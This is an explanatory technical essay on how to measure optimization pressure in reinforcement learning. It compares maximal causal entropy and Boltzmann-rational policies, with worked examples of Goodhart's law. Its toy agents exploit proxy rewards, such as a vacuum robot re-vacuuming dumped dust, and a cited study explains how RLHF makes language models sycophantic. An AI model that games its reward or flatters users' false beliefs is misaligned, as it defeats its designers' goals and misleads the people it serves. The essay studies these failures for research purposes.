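# Maximal causal entropy and Boltzmann rationality as measures of optimization pressure in reinforcement learning

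## Proxy rewards, policies and the need for a measure of optimization

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high numerical score, the reward. A designer either writes the reward by hand or trains a model on human judgments to supply it, but either way it rarely captures everything the designer cares about. The agent therefore trains on a proxy (R₁) for a true reward (R₀) that nobody has fully written down. A little training on a decent proxy usually helps with the true reward, but a lot of training can undo the gain, so the designer needs to know how much optimization is too much.

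The natural way to answer this question is to plot true reward against the amount of optimization, but it is much less obvious how to measure that amount, which researchers call optimization pressure. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) measures it using two families of partly random policies, maximal causal entropy (MCE) policies and Boltzmann-rational policies, each governed by a single coefficient. Whether that coefficient is a good measure of optimization pressure depends on what the measure is for, and explaining this requires defining some terms.

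### A robot with three actions

For example, a vacuum robot might work in a room that never runs out of dust. At each step it can sweep, empty its bag onto the floor and re-vacuum the dust, or return to its dock and stop for good. The proxy reward is the amount of dust that enters the bag, which is 2 units for sweeping and 3 for re-vacuuming. The true reward is how much cleaner the floor gets, which is 2 for sweeping and 1 for re-vacuuming, since the robot picks up a little new dust along with the old. Docking earns 0 under both rewards.

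The robot's situation (on the floor, or docked) is its state, and the three options are its actions. A policy, π, gives the probability of each action in each state; the uniform policy gives each action on the floor a probability of one third. A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of states, actions, rewards and a rule for how actions change the state. In an MDP, the next state depends only on the current state and action.

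The discounted return is the sum of the rewards over time, with a reward that arrives t steps later multiplied by γᵗ, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. With γ = ½, a robot that always sweeps earns 2 + 1 + ½ + … = 4 on both rewards. A robot that always tips earns 6 by the proxy and only 2 by the true reward. Maximizing the proxy return therefore leads to tipping, which is worse than sweeping by the true reward but still better than docking at once.

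The value of a state, V, is the expected return from that state onward. Under the uniform policy, the proxy value of being on the floor satisfies V = ⅓·0 + ⅓(2 + V/2) + ⅓(3 + V/2), which gives V = 2.5. The action value, Q, is the expected return when the agent takes a given action first and follows its policy afterwards. It is 0 for docking, 3.25 for sweeping and 4.25 for tipping. The advantage, A = Q − V, is the difference between an action's value and the policy's average, which is −2.5 for docking, 0.75 for sweeping and 1.75 for tipping. An agent raises its return by moving probability toward actions with a positive advantage. An asterisk marks values that assume optimal choices from then on. Since the best proxy return is 6, Q* is 0 for docking, 2 + 3 = 5 for sweeping and 3 + 3 = 6 for tipping.

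One more quantity describes where a policy spends its time. The occupancy measure, η, is the discounted frequency of each state and action together:

η(s, a) = Σₜ γᵗ · P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

Under the uniform policy the robot's discounted time on the floor is 1 + ⅓ + 1/9 + … = 1.5, or half a unit for each action. Multiplying by the rewards and adding gives a proxy return of 2.5, as before, and a true return of 1.5. This always works: expected return is linear in η. Karwowski and colleagues lean heavily on that fact, because the occupancy measures of all policies fill a flat-sided convex body whose corners belong to policies without randomness, and the search for a best policy becomes a linear program over it. Dividing η(s, a) by the total for its state recovers the policy wherever the agent actually goes. (Their printed formula for this step has a stray factor of 1 − γ.)

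Information theory supplies the remaining tools. The Shannon entropy of a set of probabilities, H = −Σ p log p, measures how random a choice is. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat, and an even choice among three actions has log 3 ≈ 1.10 nats, while a certain choice has none. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution P has moved from another, Q. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write it as

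D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x))

The divergence is zero when the two distributions agree. The distribution it is measured from is called the reference policy. For a language model, this is usually the model before it was trained on the reward. If the reference policy is uniform, the divergence at a single choice is log 3 minus the entropy of the policy being measured, so "always tip" is 1.10 nats away.

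Softmax turns a list of scores into probabilities by making each probability proportional to exp(β × score). The number β is the inverse temperature, and α = 1/β is the temperature, or entropy coefficient. At β = 0 every option is equally likely, and as β grows the probability concentrates on the highest score. A Boltzmann-rational policy applies softmax to Q* values. For the robot's proxy Q* values, this gives the following.

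| β | Dock | Sweep | Tip | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 2.50 | 1.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.14 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 3.83 | 2.18 |
| 0.6 | 0.02 | 0.35 | 0.63 | 5.11 | 2.62 |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 5.91 | 2.09 |
| ∞ | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 6.00 | 2.00 |

The proxy return increases with each row of the table. The true return also increases at first, while the robot is mainly learning not to dock, then peaks near β = 0.6 and falls as tipping replaces sweeping.

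### Goodhart's law

When people apply Goodhart's law to machine learning, they have this rise and fall in mind. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975, about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it". *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) traces the version most people know, that a measure stops measuring well once people start aiming at it, to a 1996 reformulation by Keith Hoskin, which Marilyn Strathern popularized a year later. Neither version describes a curve, but Karwowski and colleagues give a sharper one for reinforcement learning that does, in which optimizing the proxy improves the true objective up to a critical point and then makes it worse. The Goodhart drop is the distance from the peak to the value at full pressure. For the robot it is about 0.62, or 15% of the range between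 the worst and best possible true returns.

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, describe four ways the link between a proxy and a goal can break, only some of which make performance on the goal fall as optimization increases. Selecting for a noisy proxy also selects for the noise (regressional). Extreme proxy values may lie where the old relationship no longer holds (extremal). An intervention can change the causes that tied the proxy to the goal (causal). Other agents with their own aims can exploit the proxy (adversarial).

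Error in the proxy does not by itself force a fall. If the proxy return of every policy lies within some ε of its true return, then maximizing the proxy can cost at most 2ε of true return, and the drop can be no larger than that. Random noise can be quite harmless too. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work through the case where the proxy score equals the true score plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Among outcomes with a given proxy score, the expected true score then rises in a straight line, with slope

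Var(true) / (Var(true) + Var(noise))

With equal variances, half of every apparent gain is real. The designer gets less than the proxy promised, but never loses by pushing further.

Majka and El-Mhamdi drop the assumption that the goal and the error are independent, but keep both normal. Let the goal have variance a, the error have variance b, and their covariance be c. As the agent selects for higher proxy scores m, the expected goal grows like m(a + c)/(a + b + 2c). If the goal varies more than the error, c cannot fall below −a, so the slope stays positive. They call this case "benign", although the correlation between proxy and goal still shrinks to zero among the selected outcomes. The slope can turn negative when the error varies more than the goal and is strongly negatively correlated with it, but then true reward falls from the start. So when the goal and error are jointly normal,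 true reward either rises steadily or falls steadily, and does not rise first and then fall.

The tails of the proxy's error matter more than its average size. In a heavy-tailed distribution, extreme values are not very rare. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak law, under which over-optimizing is merely useless, from a strong law, under which it does harm, and shows that which one holds depends on the tail of the error. Kwa and colleagues find a similar division. If the error is light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, expected true reward grows without bound as the designer relaxes a KL penalty. If the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than the true reward's, selecting for ever higher proxy scores eventually returns expected true reward to where it began, because nearly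 every extreme score comes from an extreme error.

These are limit theorems, and a finite MDP such as the robot's has no infinite tails. Still, they show that knowing the proxy is wrong is not enough to predict the curve. Experiments in small MDPs suggest the same, since Karwowski and colleagues found a drop in only 19.3% of theirs. A designer therefore has to measure the curve, which again raises the question of what to put on the horizontal axis.

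### What could go on the axis

Training steps are the obvious candidate for a measure of optimization, because every training run already records them. Compute, the amount of arithmetic in a run, also accounts for model size, since a step of a large model takes more arithmetic than a step of a small one. When the agent searches instead of learning, as when a system draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, the number of samples can serve as the measure. KL divergence from the starting policy measures how far behavior has moved, regardless of how much training or search that took. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, treat a cap on this divergence as the limit on optimization pressure, and argue that the useful cap grows only with the logarithm of the number of human comparisons the proxy is based on. An entropy coefficient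 sets the penalty for giving up randomness, so lowering it lets the agent pursue the proxy harder.

Other authors measure optimization pressure with the proxy score itself. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) defines pressure as a threshold that keeps only the outcomes with the highest proxy scores. Raising the threshold increases the pressure and leaves fewer outcomes.

A good measure of optimization pressure needs a zero point, meaning a policy that shows no influence of the proxy. Karwowski and colleagues use the uniform policy, which suits a robot with three actions. But uniformly random text is gibberish, so for a language model the starting model is a more sensible zero point. The measure should also have a maximum, at the policy that is best by the proxy, to define full pressure. The number of training steps doesn't meet this requirement because training can always continue.

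Proxy return should never fall along the axis, because the graph is hard to interpret if it does. Suppose true reward dips between steps 10,000 and 20,000 of a training run. If proxy return dips too, the most likely explanation is that training went badly for a while, and the dip in true reward is not evidence of over-optimization.

The hardest requirement is comparability across tasks. Changing the units of reward should not change the measurement, and half pressure in one task should resemble half pressure in another. Claude Shannon gave information a common unit, the bit, and *Towards Measures of Optimisation* raises the hope that optimization could have one too. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Eliezer Yudkowsky proposes a similar approach, which counts the possible outcomes that rank at least as high as the one achieved. If only one in 1,024 does, the process has exerted 10 bits of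 optimization. The count requires only a ranking, so it does not depend on the units of reward. It also requires an agreed list of possible outcomes, and a different list gives a different number of bits.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) prove in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* that their measure has several of these properties. Rescaling or shifting the reward leaves it unchanged. It is zero for the uniform policy and reaches its upper limit for a policy that is uniquely best. However, that limit is the sum over all decisions of the logarithm of the number of options, so one three-way choice allows at most 1.10 nats and ten allow 11. A longer task offers more evidence that the agent is pursuing something, and it is reasonable to count that evidence, but the same value can then be the upper limit in one task and a tenth of the limit in another.

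KL divergence is also hard to compare across optimization methods. Gao and colleagues found that, for a similar gain, reinforcement learning moves a language model much further in KL than picking the best of n samples does, and they advise against using KL to compare the two. A policy can also drift in ways unrelated to the reward, which increases the divergence without adding any optimization.

### Pressure in training and pressure in a policy

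Three of these candidates (steps, compute and samples) describe the training process. KL divergence, proxy return and the measure by MacDermott and colleagues describe the resulting policy, and can be calculated without knowing how it was trained.

How much training a policy has had can be unrelated to how well it optimizes the proxy. If a technician types "always tip" into the vacuum robot, its policy maximizes the proxy without any training. If a loose wire feeds the robot random rewards for a million steps, training uses a lot of compute, but the robot may behave no better than chance. Measuring the policy can also mislead. MacDermott and colleagues point out that their measure can give the same high score to a policy that reliably earns the worst possible return and one that reliably earns the best, because both are very unlikely to arise by accident. They suggest adding a minus sign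 to the scores of policies that do worse than random if one wants to distinguish the two.

The finished policy may be a better basis for predicting true reward. When Gao and colleagues varied the weight on a KL penalty, true reward depended only on how far the model had moved from its initial policy, and a heavier penalty acted much like stopping the run earlier. They warn that this result could be sensitive to their training settings.

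The designer chooses the entropy coefficient before training, but in the two families each value of it also picks out a particular policy. Karwowski and colleagues could treat the setting and the policy as equivalent because they computed their policies with value iteration, which refines its estimates of value until they settle. A large neural network trained for a limited time is not guaranteed to reach the policy its coefficient picks out. Its designer may set a coefficient that corresponds to near-perfect optimization and stop the run while the policy is still close to where it started.

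## The two definitions and how they differ

The MCE and Boltzmann-rational families differ in how they value an action that leads to further choices. For an MCE policy, the action's value includes a bonus for the randomness of the agent's later choices, whereas for a Boltzmann-rational policy, it is calculated as if every later choice will be optimal. The two policies are the same when the agent has only one choice to make.

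### Deriving the MCE policy

Suppose an agent has to earn an expected return of exactly c. Many policies may do so, and the principle of maximum entropy, which the physicist Edwin Jaynes proposed in 1957, recommends the one with the highest entropy, because it is the least committed to anything beyond the requirement. For an agent that makes a series of choices, the relevant quantity is causal entropy. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, discount it in the same way as the return:

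H(π) = E[−Σₜ γᵗ log π(aₜ | sₜ)]

Wu, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Advancement*, pose the problem in this form, with c equal to the average reward in a set of observed behavior. The standard way to solve it is to introduce a Lagrange multiplier, β, which puts a price on missing the required return. The agent then maximizes

H(π) + β(J(π) − c)

where J(π) is the expected return. Since c is a constant, it has no effect on which policy is best. If the required return is higher than the agent would earn by maximizing entropy alone, β is positive, and dividing by it leaves J(π) + αH(π), with α = 1/β. The entropy coefficient is therefore an exchange rate, the amount of return that one nat of randomness is worth. One can fix the return and solve for α, or fix α and accept the return that results. Reinforcement learning usually does the second.

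The solution is easiest to see for a single decision among actions with values q(a). The agent maximizes Σ π(a)q(a) − α Σ π(a) log π(a), and its probabilities must add up to 1. Setting the derivative for each action to zero gives

q(a) − α log π(a) − α + μ = 0

where μ is a second multiplier, for the requirement that the probabilities add up to 1. So log π(a) is q(a)/α plus a constant, which means that π(a) is proportional to exp(q(a)/α). This is the softmax rule, and it follows from the trade between reward and entropy without any further assumption. Putting these probabilities back into the objective gives the highest value the agent can reach:

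V = α log Σ exp(q(a)/α)

This quantity is a "soft" maximum. It is at least the best q(a) and exceeds it by at most α log n, where n is the number of actions. With α = 1 and two actions worth 1 and 0, it is log(e + 1) ≈ 1.313, which is more than either action is worth. The agent takes the better action with probability 0.731, so expected reward contributes 0.731 and entropy contributes the other 0.582.

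For a series of decisions, the same calculation works backwards from the last one. The value of an earlier action is its immediate reward plus the discounted soft value of wherever it leads, averaged over chance. This gives the soft Bellman equations:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)]

V(s) = α log Σₐ exp(Q(s, a)/α)

Here s′ is the next state, and the policy is π(a | s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/α). Replacing the soft maximum in these equations with an ordinary one gives the standard Bellman equations, whose solution is Q*.

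When a task has no last decision to start from, one can start from any guess at the values and apply the equations repeatedly. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that each round is a contraction, meaning it brings any two guesses closer together. The equations therefore have exactly one solution, so there is exactly one MCE policy for each α above zero.

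Gleave and Toyer reach the same result by differentiating the whole objective with respect to every action probability at once. The exponent they derive for each action contains the expected later rewards minus the logarithms of the probabilities of later actions. These subtracted logarithms give the entropy of later actions, and the result is wrong without them. Wu and colleagues state in their first theorem that the MCE policy is a softmax of the plain action value, which counts only expected rewards under the policy itself. This is correct for one decision, but for several decisions that softmax generally gives a different policy.

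### From taxi routes to causal entropy

The MCE policy began as a way to predict people's behavior. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from observed behavior and infers the reward that would explain it. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) applied it to GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles over 12 weeks. They assumed that a driver's reward was a weighted sum of road features, such as miles of highway and number of left turns, and looked for a distribution over routes that matched the drivers' average features. Many distributions match those averages, so they chose the one with the most entropy, under which the probability of a route is proportional to the exponential of its total reward.

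This works for roads, where a driver who turns left ends up on the street to the left. Where actions have uncertain outcomes, the 2008 paper multiplied the probability of each path by the probability of the chance events along it, on the assumption that chance has little effect on behavior. When it does have an effect, the resulting policy is far too optimistic. Take an agent with α = 1 that can have a sure 5, or flip a coin for 10 or −10. The coin flip is worth 0 on average, but the 2008 formula values it at

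log(½e¹⁰ + ½e⁻¹⁰) ≈ 9.31

and the agent flips the coin 99% of the time. If it averages over the coin first, as the soft Bellman equations do, it flips less than 1% of the time. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, describe the error as letting the agent pay a penalty, the logarithm of an outcome's probability, to ignore the fact that the outcome is random. For a fair coin the penalty is only 0.69, which is a small price for a guaranteed 10. Gleave and Toyer illustrate the same problem with an agent that can take a long, safe path to its goal or a shortcut that may end somewhere bad.

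The choice of entropy matters too. Gleave and Toyer show that the entropy of the whole history, states and actions together, is the sum of the causal entropy of the agent's choices and the entropy of the environment's responses. Maximizing this sum rewards the agent for seeking out chance events. For example, if two actions earn the same reward but a coin flip with no consequences follows the second, there are three possible histories. Maximizing the entropy of the history makes them equally likely, so the agent takes the second action two thirds of the time. If the agent maximizes causal entropy instead, it takes each action half the time.

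Another candidate is the entropy of the actions given all the states, including later ones. But later states can give the actions away. Anyone who knows that the vacuum robot is now in its dock also knows that it chose to dock, so by this measure the choice had no randomness at all. Causal entropy conditions each choice only on what has already happened:

H(A‖S) = Σₜ H(aₜ | s₁, …, sₜ, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁)

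In an MDP, only the current state matters from this history, which gives the simpler formula above. If the environment is deterministic, its responses have zero entropy, and the 2008 and 2010 methods agree.

Ziebart and colleagues also proved that if an observer knows only the average features of someone's behavior, predicting with the MCE distribution minimizes the observer's worst-case log loss over all behavior consistent with those averages. Log loss is a standard penalty for assigning low probability to what happens. Ziebart's doctoral thesis, *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (2010), presented the principle as a general technique for control and games as well as individual decisions.

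This guarantee supports MCE as a forecast. The entropy represents what the observer doesn't know, and the person whose behavior is being forecast may not be random at all. Entropy-regularized reinforcement learning uses the same equations in the other direction, to find a policy for a known reward. Tuomas Haarnoja and colleagues applied them to neural networks with soft Q-learning in 2017 and soft actor-critic in 2018. In these algorithms the entropy is real randomness in the agent's actions, which helps it explore. A measure of optimization pressure also has to treat entropy as randomness in the agent's actions, and the prediction guarantee doesn't establish whether α is a good scale for that pressure.

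### Deriving the Boltzmann-rational policy

The Boltzmann-rational policy comes from psychology and economics, though its name comes from physics, where the same formula gives the probability that a system has a certain energy. In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed that the odds between two options should not depend on what else is on offer. If someone picks tea over coffee twice as often when these are the only drinks, the ratio should still be two to one when juice joins the menu. It follows that every option a has some positive weight v(a), and that

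P(a) = v(a) / Σ v(b)

(The rule has a well-known weakness, which is that listing the same option twice increases its share.)

Luce's rule does not specify how the weights depend on value. If adding the same amount to the value of every option leaves the choice probabilities unchanged, then the ratio of the weights for values u + k and u must be the same for every u. The only continuous functions with this property are exponentials. Writing the weight as exp(u/α) gives softmax again.

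The logit model, which Daniel McFadden developed for economics in the 1970s, reaches the same formula by assuming that people make errors. The agent perceives the value of each option as u(a) + αε(a), where ε(a) is a random error, and picks whichever looks best. The errors are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution, for which the probability of a value below x is exp(−e⁻ˣ). If the error on option a is x, then a wins when every other option's error is below x + (u(a) − u(b))/α. Averaging over x gives

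P(a) = ∫ e⁻ˣ exp(−e⁻ˣ Σ exp((u(b) − u(a))/α)) dx = exp(u(a)/α) / Σ exp(u(b)/α)

where the sums run over all the options b. In this derivation α is the size of the errors.

Both arguments concern a single choice among options whose values are already known. To use them in an MDP, one has to decide what the value of an action is, and the Boltzmann-rational policy uses Q*:

π(a | s) ∝ exp(Q*(s, a)/α)

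Skalse and Abate call Boltzmann rationality a form of noisy optimality, and list it with MCE and perfect optimality as the three standard models of behavior in inverse reinforcement learning. They call β a temperature, not an inverse temperature. Boltzmann rationality is also convenient to compute, because the ordinary Bellman equations have to be solved only once, and each new α then requires only a new softmax. For MCE, the soft values depend on α, so the equations have to be solved again for each setting.

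In game theory, the corresponding idea is quantal response equilibrium, which Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced in 1995. Each player chooses noisily, usually by the logit rule, based on payoffs that account for the other players' noise. McKelvey and Palfrey later extended this to games with several moves, where the payoffs also account for noise in the player's own later moves. A Boltzmann-rational agent doesn't account for its own later noise, because Q* is calculated as if all its later actions will be optimal.

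### Two choices in a row

The policies differ even in a hypothetical task with two choices. An agent can go Left, which ends the task with a reward of 1, or Right, which leads to a second choice between rewards of 1 and 0. There is no discounting, and α = 1.

Both policies treat the second choice the same way because nothing follows it. They take the reward of 1 with probability e/(e + 1) = 0.731. At the first choice, the Boltzmann agent values both directions at 1, because a perfect agent would earn 1 either way, so it goes Right half the time. The MCE agent values Left at 1 and Right at 1.313, the soft value of the second choice, so it goes Right with probability 0.578.

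The last row of the table shows a third agent, which values Right at 0.731, the reward it can expect given its own noisy choice later. Its policy is the one in Wu and colleagues' theorem, and is also the one-player case of McKelvey and Palfrey's model for games with several moves.

| Policy | Value of Right | Probability of Right | Return | Causal entropy | Return + entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
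| Boltzmann | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.866 | 0.984 | 1.850 |
| MCE | 1.313 | 0.578 | 0.845 | 1.017 | 1.862 |
| Softmax of own expected return | 0.731 | 0.433 | 0.884 | 0.936 | 1.820 |

The MCE policy has the highest total in the last column because it maximizes that total. Its return is 0.021 lower than the Boltzmann policy's, and its causal entropy is 0.033 nats higher. Lowering α to about 0.856 gives an MCE policy with the same return as the Boltzmann policy, 0.866, but a causal entropy of 0.995 nats instead of 0.984, so the Boltzmann policy is more predictable than its return requires.

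Which policy makes sense depends on where the randomness comes from. The Boltzmann policy is the natural model if it comes from mistakes that the agent doesn't foresee. An agent that foresees its mistakes, and regards them as mistakes, would follow the third policy. The MCE policy fits an agent that benefits from varying its choices. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) points out that the economist John Rust had derived the same policy and equations in a different way. His agents behave optimally, but random shocks that an outside economist cannot see affect their preferences at each step. If the shocks follow the Gumbel distribution and average zero, the expected value of choosing the best option after seeing them is exactly α log Σ exp(u/α). A later choice is then worth more than its best visible reward, because the agent will see the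 shocks before it chooses.

Skalse and Abate also defend MCE as a model of people with limited abilities, who would avoid plans that are sensitive to mistakes. Their example is a traveler who takes a direct train instead of a slightly faster route with connections that are easy to miss. The analogy works when both routes involve the same number of choices, because MCE then favors the one where a wrong choice does less harm. But if Left is the direct train and Right is the route on which the traveler can board the wrong train, MCE favors Right, and the third agent goes Left most often.

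The vacuum robot shows the difference in a longer task. Sweeping and tipping both return the robot to the same position, so both policies give them the same relative odds. The MCE robot is less likely to dock than the Boltzmann robot, because docking ends the task and leaves no further choices. At α = 5, the Boltzmann robot docks with probability 0.14 at each step and the MCE robot with probability 0.08. As a result, the MCE robot gets a higher proxy return (4.37 against 3.83) and a higher true return (2.48 against 2.18). At α = 1, both robots dock less than 0.2% of the time, and the policies are almost identical.

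At the same α, the MCE policy earned less than the Boltzmann policy in the Left/Right task but earns more here. The same coefficient can therefore correspond to different amounts of optimization in the two families, so a reported α is ambiguous unless the family is named.

### From models of behavior to a scale of pressure

Karwowski and colleagues turned both models into definitions of optimization pressure. Their Definition 3 is the MCE policy, the best policy for the adjusted reward R(s, a) + αH(π(s)), where H(π(s)) is the entropy of the choice in state s. Their Definition 4 is the Boltzmann-rational policy. In both, α can be any positive number, and they use it to define a bounded scale:

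λ = e^(−α)

The scale λ approaches 0 as α grows without limit, and 1 as α shrinks to zero. Expected return on the reward being optimized reportedly rises with λ. A result that holds under both definitions is less likely to be a quirk of one of them.

Plotting against λ instead of β changes the shape of a curve. For the Boltzmann robot, true return peaked near β = 0.6, where α is 1.67 and λ is 0.19. At β = 0.2 in the earlier table, λ is only 0.007, but true return has already made more than half of its climb to the peak. A graph with λ on the horizontal axis would squeeze that part of the climb into a nearly vertical line at the left edge. λ also depends on how large α is relative to 1, a number that has no special meaning unless the units of reward are fixed.

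The paper's list of experimental settings contains a notational slip. It gives the pressure as λ = −log(x), with x from 0.01 to 0.99, but x = 0.01 gives 4.6, and λ cannot exceed 1. The formula makes sense if it gives α instead, with x as the pressure, so the experiments apparently ran from α ≈ 4.6 down to α ≈ 0.01.

### When several actions tie

Both definitions approach full pressure, λ = 1, but never reach it, because α must be positive. In this limit, the two families approach the same policy if each state has only one best action, but can approach different policies if several actions tie for best.

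As α shrinks, the Boltzmann policy spreads its probability evenly over the actions with the highest Q* in each state, wherever those actions lead. The MCE policy approaches the optimal policy with the most causal entropy. To see why, compare the MCE policy π with any optimal policy π′. Since π maximizes return plus α times entropy,

J(π) + αH(π) ≥ J(π′) + αH(π′)

No policy has a higher return than π′, so π must have at least as much entropy as π′. The return of π is below the best return by at most α times the difference in their entropies, and this bound goes to zero as α does. In the limit, π is therefore optimal and has at least as much causal entropy as any other optimal policy.

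Ziebart and colleagues illustrated the difference in 2008 with three equally good routes from A to B. One separates from the others at the start, and the other two share a first stretch of road before they split. The maximum entropy model gives each route a probability of one third, while softmax over Q* gives 50% to the separate route and 25% to each of the others. These probabilities are the same at every α, so changing the optimization pressure does not remove the difference. On the return trip from B to A, the branches come in a different order, so the softmax probabilities change even though the roads are the same. The maximum entropy model also predicted the routes of taxi drivers in their study slightly better.

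Discounting narrows the gap. If the two later routes split one step after the first choice and γ = ½, the MCE policy gives them a combined probability of 0.59 instead of 0.67. The Left/Right task also has a tie at the first choice, but there the gap disappears at very small α. The second choice has a single best action, so randomizing there doesn't help, and both policies go Right half the time.

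Routes that tie under the proxy can differ in true reward. If the separate route has a true reward of 1 and the other two have 0, true return at full pressure is ½ under the Boltzmann definition and ⅓ under MCE, although both policies are optimal under the proxy. The size of the Goodhart drop can therefore depend on the family as well. Such ties may be fairly common in the experiments by Karwowski and colleagues, who set between 10% and 90% of the reward values to zero. Near-ties matter too, because the smallest α they list is about 0.01. At that setting, two actions whose values differ by 0.005 have probabilities of 0.62 and 0.38.

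## What changing the coefficient does to a policy

Lowering α makes randomness worth less to the agent. For MCE policies, this always raises proxy return, and the proof is short. Karwowski and colleagues state the same result for Boltzmann-rational policies, but there it is false. True reward is less predictable, but its slope has a simple formula, which also connects the coefficient to training time.

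### Why MCE proxy return never falls

Take two coefficients, α₁ and α₂, with α₁ the larger, and let π₁ and π₂ be the MCE policies they pick out. J is the proxy return and H the causal entropy. Each policy is the best one at its own coefficient, so

J(π₁) + α₁H(π₁) ≥ J(π₂) + α₁H(π₂)

J(π₂) + α₂H(π₂) ≥ J(π₁) + α₂H(π₁)

Adding the two inequalities cancels the returns and leaves (α₁ − α₂)(H(π₁) − H(π₂)) ≥ 0. Since α₁ is larger than α₂, π₁ must have at least as much entropy as π₂. By the second inequality, J(π₂) − J(π₁) is at least α₂(H(π₁) − H(π₂)), which cannot be negative. So lowering α never raises entropy or reduces proxy return.

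The first inequality also implies that the gain in return is at most α₁ times the entropy lost. When the coefficient changes from α₁ to α₂, the agent therefore gains between α₂ and α₁ units of return per nat of entropy lost.

The proof does not depend on states, transitions or discounting. It also works when the objective penalizes KL divergence from a reference policy, with the divergence replacing lost entropy. It does require each policy to be exactly optimal for its coefficient.

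The result also follows from convexity. For a fixed policy, βJ(π) + H(π) is a straight line in β with slope J(π). The best achievable total at each β is the upper edge of all these lines. This edge is convex, so its slope, which is the return of the best policy, never decreases as β grows. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) uses the same convexity to infer rewards from demonstrations. Its analysis of which rewards lead to identical behavior also implies that, in tasks of fixed length, either every change in β changes the policy or the proxy has no influence on the policy at any β.

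### Ten actions, one of them an exploit

An agent makes a single choice among ten actions, each with a proxy reward and a true reward. Five are duds, worth 0 under both rewards. Four are good actions, worth 1 under both. The last is an exploit, with a proxy reward of 2 and a true reward of 0. Because the agent chooses only once, the MCE and Boltzmann policies are the same, and each action's probability is proportional to exp(βR₁).

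| β | Proxy reward | True reward | KL from uniform (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.400 | 0 |
| 0.805 | 1.00 | 0.472 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 1.10 | 0.467 | 0.26 |
| 2 | 1.56 | 0.332 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 1.82 | 0.164 | 1.56 |
| 5 | 1.97 | 0.026 | 2.14 |

Proxy reward necessarily rises as β increases. Between β = 1 and β = 2, it rises by 0.45 while the policy loses 0.67 nats of entropy. This is a gain of 0.68 per nat lost, which lies between the corresponding values of α, 1 and 0.5.

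As β increases, true reward rises while the policy is mainly shifting probability away from the duds, and falls once it is mainly shifting probability from the good actions to the exploit. The peak is at e^(2β) = 5, or β ≈ 0.805 (in these units of reward), where the five duds have a combined probability of 26%, the same as the exploit. At the peak, the policy is only 0.17 nats from uniform, out of a possible 2.30. At β = log 5 ≈ 1.61, twice the β of the peak, true reward is back to 0.400, the same as for an agent that chooses at random, and it falls below that at any higher β.

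### The slope of true reward

The peak can also be found without plotting the curve. Let J₀ and J₁ be the expected true and proxy rewards. The logarithm of an action's probability is βR₁(a) minus a term that is the same for every action, and the derivative of that common term is J₁. So

d log π(a)/dβ = R₁(a) − J₁

An action gains probability if its proxy reward is above the current average, and loses it otherwise. Multiplying by π(a)R₀(a) and adding over the actions gives

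dJ₀/dβ = Σ π(a)R₀(a)(R₁(a) − J₁) = Cov(R₀, R₁)

This is the covariance of the two rewards under the agent's current policy. True reward rises as long as the covariance is positive, meaning that actions with higher proxy reward also tend to have higher true reward. An interior peak can occur only where the covariance is zero. If R₀ and R₁ are the same, the covariance is the variance of the proxy, which is never negative, and this confirms the monotonicity result for a single decision.

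In the ten-action example, the covariance is J₀(1 − J₁). It starts at 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 and reaches zero when average proxy reward is 1, which matches the table. The two rewards stay fixed, and the covariance changes sign because the policy shifts its weight to different actions. A correlation measured on the starting policy's behavior is therefore only reliable for the first part of the curve.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use the same covariance to explain why language models trained on human preferences can become more likely to endorse a user's false beliefs. They call β an optimization pressure parameter. They show that, for small β, a behavior becomes more common if responses with the behavior have a higher average reward than responses without it. For larger β, the comparison is between the two groups' averages of exp(βR₁), which give more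 weight to the highest rewards as β increases.

Their condition explains where the ten-action agent falls below its starting point. The good actions all have exp(βR₁) = e^β, while the other six actions average (5 + e^(2β))/6. At β = 1 the two values are 2.72 and 2.06, so the agent chooses good actions more often than it did at the start. At β = 2 they are 7.39 and 9.93, and it chooses good actions less often than at the start. Pressure helps at first because the good actions have the higher average proxy reward (1 against ⅓). But the exploit has the highest proxy reward of any single action, so more pressure eventually favors it.

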